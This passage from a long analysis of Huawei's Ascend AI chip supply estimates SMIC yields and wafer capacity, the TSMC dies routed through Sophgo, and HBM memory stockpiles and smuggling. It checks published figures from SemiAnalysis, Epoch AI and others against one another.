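News reports also disagreed about the yield needed for commercial viability. Reuters wrote that advanced chips need more than 70%. According to TrendForce, the Financial Times reported that Huawei's line had become profitable at about 40% and that the company was aiming for 60%. Chinese customers cut off from Nvidia's best chips may pay enough to cover the cost of many defective dies, so profitability is weak evidence about yield.

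Yoon's definition of yield (functional chips in a batch) doesn't distinguish dies from packages, and neither does the 40% figure. If 40% is the die yield, a wafer has 32 good dies, enough for 16 910Cs, of which 12 work after packaging at a 75% yield. If the 40% already includes packaging losses, the die yield is about 53% and the wafer produces 16 working 910Cs, a third more.

Morgan Stanley was less optimistic. It estimated the 910B's yield at 30% in 2025 and expected 70% by 2027, according to Wccftech's *Morgan Stanley Guts SMIC’s Huawei AI GPU Revenue By More Than 50%*. The 910B has one logic die, so these are probably die yields. To get from 30% to 70% in two years, SMIC would have to cut its defect density by about 70%.

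Assuming every figure is the yield of a 665 mm² die, the table shows what a 400 mm² die would yield at the same defect density.

| Basis for the yield | Yield, 665 mm² die | Defects per cm² | Good dies per wafer | Yield, 400 mm² die | Good dies per wafer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI's phone chip at 70% | 18% | 0.26 | 14 | 35% | 50 |
| Reuters, 910C, November 2024 | 20% | 0.24 | 16 | 38% | 54 |
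| Morgan Stanley, 910B, 2025 | 30% | 0.18 | 24 | 48% | 69 |
| Financial Times, early 2025 | 40% | 0.14 | 32 | 58% | 82 |
| Reuters, 910B, November 2024 | 50% | 0.10 | 40 | 66% | 94 |
| Morgan Stanley, 910B, forecast for 2027 | 70% | 0.05 | 56 | 81% | 115 |

The estimate based on Epoch AI's phone chip nearly matches the reports of 20%, but it relies on an assumed figure of 70%, so it doesn't independently confirm them. The advantage of the smaller die shrinks as the process improves, from about 3.5 times as many good dies per wafer in the first row to about twice as many in the last.

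In 2026, Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue* still described SMIC's 7 nm-class process as producing substantially fewer good dies per wafer than TSMC's equivalents. TrendForce had earlier called N+2 the most stable and highest-yielding of China's advanced processes, which suggests that the 950 moved from N+2 to a lower-yielding process, N+3. If so, N+3's lower yield offset some of what Huawei gained from the smaller die.

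### SMIC's wafers and Ascend's share

Patel and colleagues at SemiAnalysis estimated that SMIC could process 45,000 wafers a month at 7 nm and below by the end of 2025, 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027. They called these estimates conservative. SMIC could expand despite the export controls because it had stockpiled equipment, often from Japanese and Dutch suppliers whose governments adopted matching rules months after the US did, or not at all.

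SMIC said its total capacity at the end of 2025 was 1.059 million 8-inch-equivalent wafers a month, according to TrendForce. That equals about 470,000 12-inch (300 mm) wafers, which have 2.25 times the area. SemiAnalysis's 45,000 would be a little under 10% of the total.

Other figures are much lower. Tom's Hardware reports that SMIC aimed to increase its 7 nm and 5 nm production fivefold over two years, to 100,000 wafers a month, which implies a starting point of about 20,000. It also puts SMIC's total capacity at 22 nm and below at 30,000 to 50,000 wafers a month in 2025. SemiAnalysis's 45,000 would leave at most 5,000 of those for the older processes.

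Timing may explain part of the gap, because SemiAnalysis gave a figure for the end of the year. Multiplying 45,000 by 12 would also overstate SMIC's capacity for 2025, since its monthly capacity was lower earlier in the year.

Ascend's share of those wafers is harder to estimate than the total. Fortune (2024) relayed a report that Huawei used one facility for both its phone processors and its AI chips. The two therefore competed for wafers, and the yield formula shows why phone processors often got them. About 459 Kirin 9020 dies fit on a wafer, and at a 70% yield, 321 of them work. At the same defect density, a wafer used for Ascend dies would supply seven 910Cs.

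Patel and colleagues expected this to change. They argued that Huawei could cut back on phone processors without hurting China's phone industry, because rivals such as Oppo and Xiaomi could still have theirs made at TSMC. They also believed Huawei was getting its server CPUs and network switches from TSMC through shell companies, which would free more of SMIC's wafers for Ascend.

But Cambricon, a Chinese rival of Huawei in AI chips, also needs SMIC's advanced wafers, and TrendForce named the shortage of them as a threat to Cambricon's growth. SMIC's factories ran at an average of 93.5% of capacity in 2025, so little equipment was idle. For Ascend to get many more wafers, SMIC would have to build new lines or take wafers from other customers.

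Huawei's reported production plans required surprisingly few wafers. The Financial Times reported that Huawei planned to make 100,000 910Cs and 300,000 910Bs in 2025, according to TrendForce. These would need 500,000 dies, because each 910C uses two. At the newspaper's 40% yield, each wafer produces 32 good dies, so SMIC could have made all 500,000 with about 1,300 wafers a month, or 3% of SemiAnalysis's capacity figure.

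The 2026 plan was larger. *Huawei doubles AI chip output* (Gao, 2025), published by Bloomberg, put it at up to 1.6 million dies. If SMIC made all of them new at 665 mm², it would need about 4,200 wafers a month at a 40% yield and 8,300 at 20%. That is 7% to 14% of SMIC's advanced capacity if the capacity is 60,000 wafers a month, and 21% to 42% if it is 20,000. At the lower capacity, Huawei would have to take a sizable part of SMIC's advanced production away from phones and other customers. The disagreement about SMIC's capacity therefore matters as much as the one about its yield.

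### Could 20,000 wafers make millions of dies a month?

Patel and colleagues wrote that SMIC needed at most 20,000 wafers a month "to produce millions of Ascend die per month". At 80 dies per wafer, 20,000 wafers hold 1.6 million dies, so the claim is impossible for the 910C even at a perfect yield. At yields of 20% to 40%, the same wafers would supply 320,000 to 640,000 good dies a month.

Even with the 400 mm² die, SMIC would still need a 70% yield to make two million good dies, because 143 dies per wafer gives only 2.9 million candidates.

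"Month" is probably a mistake for "year". At those yields, 20,000 wafers a month would supply 3.8 million to 7.7 million good 910C dies a year, which fits the claim. The same article also says SMIC could make tens of millions of dies a year if it gave Ascend all of its capacity. That fits a yearly reading too, since the formula gives 11.5 million to 23 million good dies a year at 60,000 wafers a month.

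Patel and colleagues' larger conclusion, that SMIC would stop being the main limit on Ascend output, still holds after the correction if their capacity figures are about right. But their most optimistic case, more than 5 million 910Cs in 2026, would need at least 10 million good dies. At 20,000 wafers a month, that is 42 good dies per wafer, a yield of 52%, slightly above the best figure in the press reports. With a lower yield, Huawei would need more than 20,000 wafers a month.

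### Huawei's own fabs

SMIC might not remain Huawei's only domestic source of logic dies. Patel and colleagues reported that Huawei's spending on chipmaking equipment rose from almost nothing in 2022 to $7.3 billion in 2024, 27% more than in 2023, making it the world's fourth-largest buyer. SiCarrier, a toolmaker that they say Huawei created to copy foreign equipment, had raised $2.8 billion.

They believed that Huawei owned and ran a group of new factories, though SMIC still handled all of Huawei's high-volume production in September 2025. They cited reporting that the new factories could together produce more than SMIC by 2026.

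A forecast for 2026 that adds a full year of Huawei's own wafers to SMIC's probably counts too many dies. In 2026 Tom's Hardware still described two dedicated Huawei plants, whose ownership was unclear, as additions that could overtake comparable SMIC lines "once fully operational". Equipment spending is a poor guide to near-term output, because a new factory has to install its machines and then work through the same low early yields that SMIC did.

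### How far apart reasonable estimates can be

Estimates of capacity range from 20,000 to 60,000 wafers a month, and estimates of yield range from 20% to 50%. If Ascend's share of capacity is between 5% and 20%, the highest estimate of output is 30 times the lowest. For 665 mm² dies, the range is 192,000 to 5.8 million good dies a year.

The US government's figure for 2025, Kessler's limit of 200,000, also falls inside this range. With 20,000 wafers a month, a 10% share for Ascend and a 20% yield, SMIC would make 384,000 good dies a year, enough for 192,000 910Cs before packaging losses, just under the limit. The match may be a coincidence, but it shows that one can reach his number without absurd assumptions about SMIC, as long as the number excludes the dies that Huawei already had from TSMC.

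## Adding the dies that TSMC made

Huawei also had 2 to 3 million Ascend dies that TSMC had made for another customer after the 2020 ban on supplying Huawei. Patel and colleagues at SemiAnalysis thought Ascend output in 2024 and 2025 would have been much lower without these dies.

### How the dies came to light

In October 2024, TechInsights took apart a Huawei Atlas 300T A2, a card for training AI models, and concluded that TSMC had made the logic die in its Ascend 910B. Asia Times dates the firm's report to 9 October. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC halts Ascend 910B shipments to firm* notes that earlier accounts had named SMIC as the maker.

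The Reuters report *TSMC told US of chip in Huawei product after TechInsights finding* (Freifeld, 2024) says that TechInsights told TSMC of its finding before publishing it, and that TSMC then alerted the US Commerce Department. TrendForce's *TSMC Alerts U.S. to Possible AI Chip Violation Involving Huawei’s 910B* (2024) says instead that TSMC alerted the US after receiving an order for a chip similar to the 910B. In that case, TSMC might have caught the order before making any chips.

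TSMC's account fits Freifeld's version better. TSMC wrote in its 2024 annual report that in October of that year it had told the US and Taiwanese authorities about one type of chip, made for a customer, that might have ended up with a restricted company or in that company's products.

The story became public on 22 October, when Bloomberg Law's *Huawei Technologies’ Latest AI Chips Were Produced by TSMC* (2024) described a teardown of "at least one" Huawei accelerator. Huawei replied that it had not produced any chips through TSMC since the 2020 rules, which could be literally true if another company placed the orders. Huawei also said that it "has never launched the 910B chip", according to Taipei Times (2024). That is hard to reconcile with the technical documents for the 910B that CSET had studied a few months earlier.

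A few days later, Reuters' sources named the customer as Sophgo, a Chinese chip design company. According to *TSMC suspended shipments to China firm after chip found on Huawei processor*, the version of the Reuters story in the Bangladeshi newspaper Prothom Alo, Sophgo had ordered chips that matched the one on the 910B, and TSMC had stopped shipping to it. Reuters could not determine how the chip got to Huawei. Sophgo said it had complied with all laws and had never done business with Huawei, and that it had sent TSMC a detailed report to prove it.

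Sophgo seems to have been a real business, though some analysts, including those at Epoch AI, call it a shell company. Its website listed research centres in more than ten cities in China and other countries. Its co-founder Micree Zhan also co-founded Bitmain, which makes cryptocurrency mining machines. A Taiwanese research institute had said that August that Bitmain aimed to challenge Nvidia and AMD in AI chips, so an order from a Bitmain affiliate for a large AI die may not have looked strange.

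TSMC argues that a foundry can see little of what happens to its chips after delivery. This argument clearly serves TSMC's interests, but a customer with its own AI chip business would have been harder to spot than a shell company.

The US responded in November 2024, when the Commerce Department ordered TSMC to stop shipping chips to China that were 7 nm or more advanced and could be used for AI, according to Claims Journal (2025). In January 2025, the US blacklisted Sophgo, as Verdict reports. That month it also issued the Foundry Rule, which allows only approved companies to order advanced chips without a licence. CSIS expected the rule to make ordering through shell companies nearly impossible.

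In May 2025, the Bureau of Industry and Security warned that anyone who used an Ascend 910B, 910C or 910D without a licence risked breaking US export rules, because the chips had probably been designed or made with American technology in breach of those rules. Its first announcement said the warning applied to use anywhere in the world, but the bureau soon removed that wording. The warning doesn't depend on TSMC's involvement, since SMIC also uses American equipment.

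### How a teardown identifies the maker

An analyst first opens the package and photographs the bare silicon. Designers often put a name or part number in the metal layers, but this identifies the designer rather than the factory, and a company hiding an order can omit it.

The dimensions of a die's features are better evidence of which foundry made it. The analyst cuts through the die, uses an electron microscope to measure the spacing between transistor gates and between the finest wires, and compares these spacings with those of chips whose maker is known. Each foundry process has its own set of spacings. Ahmad and Wagner used the same kind of measurement to compare SMIC's N+3 with TSMC's N6. Huawei cannot simply send SMIC a layout drawn for TSMC, because the spacings differ, so dies of the same model from the two foundries should be distinguishable.

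TechInsights did not make its 910B report public, so most outsiders could not check its measurements. The best confirmation is that TSMC, which knows what dies it made, stopped shipping to a customer and reported the matter to two governments.

TSMC made the original Ascend 910 legally until September 2020, so a TSMC die in an Ascend chip doesn't by itself prove that anyone broke the rules. Some reports confuse that production with the later orders. Tom's Hardware, for instance, writes that Sophgo's chip closely resembled the original 910, while Reuters' sources said it matched the 910B.

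The main die of the original 910 measures 456 mm², and CSIS gives 665.61 mm² for the 910B's, so the die in a 910B is not a leftover from the original chip. Reuters also dates the 910B's release to 2022, two years after the cutoff.

### The 910C samples

TechInsights (2025) announced in August that it had received the two-die 910C and completed its first analyses. Bloomberg Law's *Huawei Used TSMC, Samsung, SK Hynix Components in Top AI Chips* (2025) reports that TechInsights said in October it had found dies made by TSMC in multiple samples, along with South Korean memory. TSMC replied that the dies matched the one TechInsights had examined in 2024.

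If the reply is right, the 910Cs probably contained old stock from the Sophgo orders. But a matching design doesn't establish when TSMC made the dies, because a die made in 2025 would look the same as one made in 2023 if the design hadn't changed. TSMC's production records would show when it made them, but they are not public.

One sample can prove that TSMC made some of the dies, but estimating TSMC's share requires many more. Suppose TechInsights had tested five randomly chosen 910Cs and found TSMC dies in all of them. If half of all 910Cs had SMIC dies, the chance of that result would be 0.5⁵, or about 3%, so TSMC probably supplied more than half. If only 20% had SMIC dies, the chance would be 0.8⁵, or 33%. Testing five chips could therefore easily miss SMIC dies in a fifth of all 910Cs, or about 130,000 of the 653,000 that SemiAnalysis expected in 2025.

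Real samples are also not random. A laboratory may get several chips from one reseller, all from the same batch. The 910Cs that TechInsights had by August 2025 cannot show which dies Huawei used in the chips it made that autumn, when SemiAnalysis expected SMIC to be supplying far more dies.

In April 2025, Patel and colleagues wrote that the US government, TechInsights and others had obtained both 910Bs and 910Cs, and that "every single one used TSMC dies". They concluded that TSMC had made the vast majority of the dies in both models. They did not say how many chips anyone had opened. Still, if several groups got their samples separately and none found an SMIC die, that is better evidence than the same result from an equal number of chips from one seller.

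CSET had suggested that Huawei switched off cores in the 910B because SMIC's yield was poor. If TSMC made most of those dies, the number of active cores is weak evidence about SMIC's yield.

### How many dies TSMC supplied

CSIS qualified the officials' figure of more than 2 million dies with "if true". SemiAnalysis estimated 2.9 million in April 2025 and more than 2.9 million in September.

TrendForce's *TSMC Could Face $1B+ Penalty in U.S. Probe over Chips* (2025) cites an analyst estimate of nearly 3 million chips matching the design, which came from the AI policy researcher Lennart Heim. This is so close to 2.9 million that the two may be the same estimate, so they shouldn't count as independent evidence against CSIS's figure. CSIS's figure is also a minimum, and 2.9 million is consistent with it.

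The think tank IFP gives a total of over 3 million, but that includes all the advanced dies TSMC made for Chinese companies' AI efforts, only some of them in violation of US rules. Using it as an estimate of Huawei's stock would count other companies' dies.

SemiAnalysis's conversion of the 2.9 million dies into 910Bs and 910Cs uses every die and leaves nothing for packaging failures:

800,000 × 1 + 1,050,000 × 2 = 2,900,000 dies

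At the 80% packaging yield that Epoch AI assumes, the same dies make 640,000 working 910Bs and 840,000 working 910Cs, or 1.48 million chips instead of 1.85 million. CSIS's 2 million dies would make 800,000 working 910Cs at the same yield if all of them were used for that chip.

SMIC would have struggled to replace this supply. At a 40% yield, it gets 32 good 910C dies from a wafer, so making 2.9 million would take about 91,000 wafers. At a 20% yield, it would take about 181,000. If SMIC's 7 nm lines could process 20,000 wafers a month, the lower estimate of their capacity, Huawei would have needed all of that capacity for about four and a half to nine months.

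### Does the money match the count?

SemiAnalysis and Epoch AI both say Huawei bought about $500 million of 7 nm wafers through Sophgo. For 2.9 million dies, that is about $172 per die. At 80 dies per wafer, Huawei paid about $13,800 per wafer if every die worked, and less if some failed.

TSMC does not publish its prices, but CSET estimated in 2020 that a 7 nm wafer sold for about $9,300. At that price, $500 million would buy about 54,000 wafers, which would hold 4.3 million dies. About 67% of those dies would have to work to yield 2.9 million good ones.

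That seems reasonable for a mature process at TSMC, especially if Huawei could use dies with a few faulty cores. But TSMC may have charged more by the time Sophgo placed its orders. The next table shows how the required yield changes with the price.

| Price per wafer | Wafers for $500 million | Dies on them | Yield needed for 2.9 million | Yield needed for 2 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $9,300 | 54,000 | 4.3 million | 67% | 47% |
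| $11,000 | 45,000 | 3.6 million | 80% | 55% |
| $13,000 | 38,000 | 3.1 million | 94% | 65% |

The higher count of 2.9 million dies fits if the price was close to CSET's estimate. At $13,000, 94% of these very large dies would have to be usable to reach that count. That is hard to believe, so at that price either Huawei got fewer than 2.9 million or Sophgo paid more than $500 million. CSIS's count of 2 million fits at any of the three prices.

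The $500 million may not be an independent figure. US rules allow a fine of up to twice the value of the unauthorised transactions, as TrendForce explains. On 8 April 2025, Reuters reported that TSMC could face a penalty of $1 billion or more, and half of $1 billion is $500 million. SemiAnalysis published its figure eight days later without explaining where it came from, and may have worked backwards from the possible fine. Epoch AI gives no separate calculation. If the figure did come from the fine, the check compares the count with an estimate of the penalty, not with what Sophgo paid.

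### Was TSMC fined $1 billion?

The US investigation of TSMC had almost certainly not led to a penalty by February 2026, and there is no sign that it had by December. Two people familiar with the matter told Reuters that TSMC "could face" a penalty to settle the investigation (The Japan Times, 2025). *TSMC Could Face $1B or More Fine From US Investigation* (Cao, 2025) relayed Reuters' caution that it was unclear how and when the case might be resolved.

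The next day, Taiwan's economics minister defended TSMC as a company that obeys the law. His ministry had received no information about a fine, according to Focus Taiwan's *Economics minister defends TSMC amid Huawei-linked fine report* (2025).

A week later, Patel and colleagues wrote that TSMC "is being fined $1 billion". They cited no decision or settlement, and seem to have reported a possible penalty as an actual one. They also described the fine as only twice TSMC's profit, but the $500 million was the price of the wafers.

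The strongest evidence against a TSMC fine is a penalty paid by another company. In February 2026, the American toolmaker Applied Materials agreed to pay over $252 million for unlicensed exports to SMIC. *Applied Materials Pays $252 Million Penalty for Export Violations Involving SMIC* (2026), by the law firm Fenwick, calls this the second-highest penalty in the history of the Bureau of Industry and Security. The highest was presumably the $300 million that the hard disk maker Seagate agreed to pay in 2023 for selling to Huawei. If TSMC had already been fined $1 billion, the Applied Materials penalty would have ranked third.

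Settlements in these cases also varied widely. Applied Materials paid the maximum, twice the $126 million value of its exports. Seagate paid $300 million, or about 27% of its more than $1.1 billion in sales. On $500 million of wafers, the maximum would be $1 billion, but a settlement at Seagate's rate would be about $136 million.

### How long the stock could last

In September 2025, SemiAnalysis forecast that the TSMC dies would run out within nine months, or by about June 2026. Its own shipment figures allow a rough check. It put shipments at 507,000 units in 2024, mostly 910Bs, and its 2025 forecast requires about 1.46 million dies. If all the 2024 units had one die each, the two years together needed:

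507,000 + 1,458,000 = 1,965,000 dies

If Huawei had lost no dies in packaging and used none from SMIC, it would have had about 935,000 of the 2.9 million dies left at the end of 2025. At an 80% packaging yield, it would have used 2.46 million and had about 440,000 left. At the 2025 rate of use, the remaining dies would have run out between March and August 2026, which fits the forecast. Any dies from SMIC would have made the stock last longer.

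If Huawei started with only 2 million TSMC dies, they would have barely covered its 2024 and 2025 output even with no packaging losses. At an 80% packaging yield, SMIC would have had to supply about 460,000 of the dies used. The size of the TSMC stock therefore affects how much of the output in those years analysts should credit to SMIC.

Huawei could also have found a way to replenish its stock of dies. In April 2025, SemiAnalysis reported a rumour that Huawei was still getting TSMC wafers through another company, but said it could not verify this. CSIS thought the Foundry Rule still had a gap, because a chip designer on the approved list might order dies for Huawei for the money. It also warned that Huawei might try Samsung or Intel.

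US officials were still tightening the checks in late 2026. The Vanguard USA's *TSMC Reportedly Holds Shipments Under New BIS Chip Rule* (2026) says that a rule in effect since 19 November makes foundries presume an advanced logic chip is subject to controls unless an approved designer attests otherwise. Designers headquartered in China can no longer overcome that presumption unless they are approved or authorised. TSMC reportedly held several shipments while it checked its customers, but the company had not confirmed this. The rule would make another order like Sophgo's harder to place, though it came two years after TSMC stopped that order.

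Nobody outside Huawei has published a count of the dies that remain. In 2026, Epoch AI estimated that Huawei had used much of its foreign stockpile of logic and memory in 2025, and assumed in its model that Huawei would use the rest in 2026. It expected the remaining foreign memory to be enough for another 430,000 910Cs that year. At an 80% packaging yield, those would need 1.075 million dies, more than double the 440,000 left in the calculation above. If both estimates are right, SMIC would have to make more than 600,000 of the dies.

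Huawei can't use the TSMC dies in its newer chips. The Ascend 950 has a different, smaller die, so any TSMC dies still in storage can only go into 910Bs and 910Cs.

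## Checking the chip count against the supply of memory

After counting the dies from SMIC and TSMC, a forecaster still has to estimate how many of them Huawei could pair with memory, at four stacks of HBM per die.

### Why memory became the tighter limit

Huawei could turn to SMIC when TSMC stopped making Ascend dies, but it had no similar fallback for HBM. Reuters' *China's CXMT to start advanced AI memory production despite poor yields* puts SK Hynix's share of global HBM revenue in the second quarter of 2026 at 50%, Samsung's at 33% and Micron's at 18%, which together make up the whole market after rounding. In December 2024, the US government barred all three from selling HBM to China.

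China's requests in trade talks are also consistent with memory being the scarcest input. Patel and colleagues reported in September 2025 that Chinese negotiators had asked the US to relax its HBM controls, but had not asked for more access to TSMC or for lithography machines. This isn't proof, because negotiators may ask for what they think they can get.

A new HBM maker also has to master three technologies, which *How Far Can Chinese HBM Go?* (Zakaria, 2025) lists as the DRAM dies, the base die that carries signals in and out of the stack, and the packaging that joins the layers. In late 2025 CXMT, the most likely Chinese supplier, was three generations behind the leaders in DRAM alone.

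### The stockpile

Nearly every figure for how much foreign HBM China had comes from SemiAnalysis. Patel and colleagues estimated that Samsung had directly supplied 11.4 million stacks, including 7 million shipped between the announcement of the December 2024 controls and the compliance deadline. Other suppliers and routes brought the estimated total to 13 million.

If Samsung shipped 7 million stacks in December, it shipped more that month than in the whole period before it. Samsung could not have started making them in response to the announcement, because HBM takes months to produce. But US officials and the press had signalled the restrictions long in advance, and Samsung had spare HBM because it had won little business from the makers of Western AI chips. Patel and colleagues also write that Samsung exported as much as it could "in that one quarter", so some of the 7 million may have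 left in October or November.

They describe the controls as covering anything more advanced than HBM2E, an older generation of the memory. That can't be quite right if the stockpile was mostly HBM2E, as Epoch AI believes, because Samsung would then have had no deadline for shipping it. There is better evidence that the stockpile was mostly HBM2E. The HBM in TechInsights' 910C samples was an older generation, according to Bloomberg Law, and the samples had parts from both Samsung and SK Hynix.

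Samsung and SK Hynix told The Information that they comply with export rules, and SK Hynix said it had not supplied Huawei since 2020, as Stan reports. These statements are compatible with the teardown if Huawei got the memory through other companies. Patel and colleagues allege that Samsung sold stacks to Chinese customers who passed them on to Huawei. In these statements, neither company confirmed or disputed the count of 13 million, and no one has published shipping records that would settle it.

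### How much was left for 2026

Epoch AI worked out what remained of the stockpile by subtracting the memory in the chips that Huawei had already made. It assumed that Huawei got 80% of the 13 million stacks and that 80% of packages worked:

Huawei's stacks: 13,000,000 × 0.80 = 10,400,000

Used for 910Bs: 300,000 × 4 ÷ 0.80 = 1,500,000

Used for 910Cs: 610,000 × 8 ÷ 0.80 = 6,100,000

Left over: 10,400,000 − 7,600,000 = 2,800,000

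More 910Cs: 2,800,000 ÷ 8 × 0.80 = 280,000

The 80% share is the weakest input. Epoch AI does not give a source for it here, but it uses the same share for smuggled memory, where it explains that 80% is in line with Huawei's share of China's AI computing output. That reasoning is a little circular, since a company's output depends on how much memory it got. The true share could be lower, because rivals such as Cambricon also needed HBM and had the same warning that the controls were coming, or higher if Samsung's customers were mostly buying for Huawei.

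The next table changes only the share and keeps Epoch AI's other assumptions.

| Huawei's share of the stockpile | Stacks for Huawei | Left for 2026 | Further 910Cs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 7.8 million | 0.2 million | 20,000 |
| 70% | 9.1 million | 1.5 million | 150,000 |
| 80% | 10.4 million | 2.8 million | 280,000 |
| 90% | 11.7 million | 4.1 million | 410,000 |
| 100% | 13.0 million | 5.4 million | 540,000 |

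Each percentage point of the share corresponds to 13,000 chips. The share can't be much below 58%, because at 58% Huawei would have used its whole stock on the chips that Epoch AI thinks it had already made.

A lower packaging yield reduces the estimate twice, because the earlier chips used more memory and the remaining memory makes fewer new ones. At the 75% yield that CSIS heard from industry sources, the estimate falls from 280,000 chips to 215,000, and at 90% it rises to 410,000. A share of 70% with a yield of 75% leaves enough memory for about 93,000 chips, while 90% for both leaves enough for about 556,000.

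The result also depends on which chips are subtracted. Epoch AI counts 910,000 chips from late 2024 and 2025. SemiAnalysis put shipments for all of 2024 and 2025 at 1.31 million. If all the 2024 chips were 910Bs and all the memory came from the 13 million stacks, those shipments used 9.8 million stacks at an 80% packaging yield. Huawei would then have had about 575,000 stacks left, enough for only 57,000 more 910Cs. The right count depends on when the 13 million stacks began to arrive. Epoch AI says they were bought in the last few months of 2024, but Patel and colleagues give no starting date.

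This calculation helps explain SemiAnalysis's claim that memory was already limiting output in 2025. If no packages had failed and Huawei had received all 13 million stacks, the chips in SemiAnalysis's shipment figures would have used only 7.9 million, leaving enough at the end of 2025 for another 640,000 910Cs. Memory comes close to running out only after allowing for failed packages and for the stacks that other Chinese companies bought.

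Patel and colleagues expected the foreign HBM to run out by the end of 2025, but some seems to have lasted much longer. In late November 2026, unwire.hk's *華為將發表客製化 HBM 論文 數據接腳是 HBM4 標準兩倍* (2026), which draws on Bloomberg, described China's stock of foreign HBM as gradually shrinking. That stock could include memory that belongs to Huawei's rivals or that entered China after the ban.

### Memory resold after the ban

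Epoch AI's full estimate for the 910C in 2026 is 430,000 chips. This is 150,000 more than the 280,000 figure because Epoch AI assumes that Huawei used smuggled HBM for some of its 2025 chips, which left more of the stockpile for 2026.

Patel and colleagues at SemiAnalysis alleged that Samsung memory continued to reach China in 2025 through two companies that sold it attached to chips that did not work. Because the companies' revenue had returned to normal, they believed this trade had stopped by September, after they exposed it, but they thought there could be other sources.

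No one has measured the volume of smuggled HBM. Epoch AI estimated it from the monthly revenue filings of the two companies, which it describes as Samsung distributors. It counted all revenue above their usual level as sales of smuggled HBM, converted that revenue to gigabytes at $15 each, and assigned 80% of the memory to Huawei. Working back from the 150,000 chips gives excess revenue of around $450 million for 2025. Revenue can also rise for ordinary reasons, and Epoch AI calls the result "highly speculative".

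The price matters as much as the revenue, because at $30 per gigabyte instead of $15, the same money buys half as much memory. A Shenzhen broker told The Information in 2026 that one unit of HBM3E, a newer type than the stockpiled memory, cost about $4,000, up from several hundred dollars a year earlier. If a unit is a single stack of 24 or 36 gigabytes, that is $111 to $167 per gigabyte. The distributors presumably received much less than the final buyer paid, but $15 still looks low for 2026.

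Epoch AI may also have counted some memory twice. SemiAnalysis's total of 13 million stacks includes 1.6 million from "other providers and methods of shipment", and Patel and colleagues state the total just after describing the alleged resale. The 150,000 chips would need 1.5 million stacks of the same size as those in the stockpile. If the 1.6 million already includes the resold memory, Epoch AI should not have added it again, and its estimate for the 910C falls back to 280,000.

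The evidence that the grey-market trade in HBM exists is stronger than the evidence of its size. Mint's *Chinas AI chipmakers raise prices as high-bandwidth memory shortage bites*, a Reuters story from September 2026, cites industry sources who said that Chinese chipmakers increasingly relied on grey-market HBM and paid several times what it costs abroad. The Information spoke to smugglers and to Huawei's customers, but TechRadar, which Stan quotes, pointed out that its report gave no shipment volumes, seizures or failure rates. Many stacks crack or warp on the way, so even an accurate count of the stacks that crossed the border would overstate how many Huawei could use.

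### Did output fall in 2026?

SemiAnalysis had forecast that output would fall to 250,000 to 300,000 chips in 2026. That forecast would hold only if Huawei had no foreign stock left, smugglers brought in no more, and every Ascend needed HBM. Epoch AI's breakdown of 2026 output by type of memory suggests that none of these conditions was true.

| Memory | Chip | Epoch AI's estimate for 2026 |
|---|---|---|
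| Chinese, not HBM | 950PR | 750,000 |
| Foreign HBM from the stockpile | 910C | 430,000 |
| Chinese HBM from CXMT and XMC | 950DT | 240,000 |
| HBM smuggled in 2026 | 950DT | 80,000 |

The sum is 1.5 million chips, nearly double Epoch AI's figure of 800,000 for 2025. These numbers are modelled, but the forecast that output will fall is wrong even if several of them are badly off. Even if the Chinese makers delivered no usable HBM, output would drop below the 2025 level only if Huawei made fewer than 290,000 of the 950PR, well under half of what Epoch AI expects.

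SemiAnalysis did better on the narrower question of how many chips China could make with its own HBM. Its estimate of 250,000 to 300,000 is close to Epoch AI's 240,000, although the chips are different. The two estimates also roughly agree in gigabytes. SemiAnalysis's 2 million stacks of 16 GB hold 32 million GB, and 240,000 of the 96 GB version of the 950DT would need about 29 million GB at an 80% packaging yield. But Epoch AI took its figures for CXMT's wafers from SemiAnalysis, so the agreement is little evidence that either estimate is right.

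Epoch AI estimates 750,000 chips with HBM, slightly fewer than in 2025, so all of the growth comes from a chip that probably doesn't use HBM.

### The 950PR and its slower memory

Patel and colleagues wrote in 2025 that China could use slower memory such as LPDDR, but that it would not suit leading language models or large-scale services. Huawei avoided part of this problem by using the slower memory only in a chip meant for prefill.

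A simple calculation shows what the slower memory costs in decode. If the weights that a chip reads for each new token take up 80 gigabytes, its memory bandwidth sets a ceiling on how often it can read them:

950PR: 1,600 GB/s ÷ 80 GB = 20 times a second

910C: 3,200 GB/s ÷ 80 GB = 40 times a second

950DT: 4,000 GB/s ÷ 80 GB = 50 times a second

The 950PR would be less than half as fast as the 950DT. In prefill, a chip processes many prompt tokens each time it reads the weights, so it spends less of its time waiting for data.

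CXMT's ordinary products make this design plausible. Its fastest LPDDR5X runs at 10.7 gigabits per second per data line, according to Tom's Hardware's *The state of China's memory industry in 2026* (2026). About 1,200 such lines would provide the 950PR's 1.6 terabytes per second. That is a lot of lines for LPDDR, but only slightly more than the 1,024 in one HBM3E stack.

Huawei still calls the memory HBM, and Tom's Hardware accepts that label, listing the Atlas 350, a card built on the 950PR, with 112 gigabytes of HBM. Huawei had announced the 950PR with 128 gigabytes. It has not explained the difference, which could be a memory module that it switched off or space that the chip reserves for correcting errors. The card's price rose in 2026 as HBM became scarcer, but ordinary DRAM also became more expensive that year, so the increase does not show which type of memory the card uses.

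Epoch AI notes that Huawei's roadmap shows no plan to use LPDDR again through 2029. Huawei seems to have used it to keep production going until China could make enough HBM.

### CXMT's progress

Reports have repeatedly described Chinese HBM production as further along than it was. In August 2024, *China's CXMT begins mass-producing HBM2 memory well ahead of schedule* (Tom's Hardware) relayed a DigiTimes report that CXMT had started mass-producing HBM2 about two years early, with an unknown yield. A year later, Patel and colleagues wrote that CXMT had not shipped much HBM of any kind. In October 2025, *CXMT, Huawei align on HBM3 ahead of China's 2026 AI memory leap* (DigiTimes) reported that CXMT had sent Huawei samples of HBM3 and planned to mass-produce it in 2026.

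By about September 2026, CXMT had reportedly begun risk production of the next generation of memory, HBM3E, which means making a limited quantity before the process is fully qualified. Tom's Hardware's *CXMT reportedly begins risk production of HBM3E memory* reports that Cambricon and Alibaba's chip unit, T-Head, were testing it and could use it in products in 2027. In October, Reuters' sources said that CXMT would begin limited production within two months, with 20% to 30% of its HBM3E usable, compared with about 70% at SK Hynix.

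The difference between these yields is large, but it may come from a modest difference in how well each layer turns out. If a stack has eight layers and one bad layer ruins it:

stack yield = (yield of one layer)⁸

A stack yield of 25% then corresponds to 84% per layer, and 70% corresponds to 96%. If CXMT got each layer up to 92%, its stack yield would double to about 51%. Tall stacks are hard to make because the yield falls with each added layer. At 84% per layer, only about one in eight 12-layer stacks would work.

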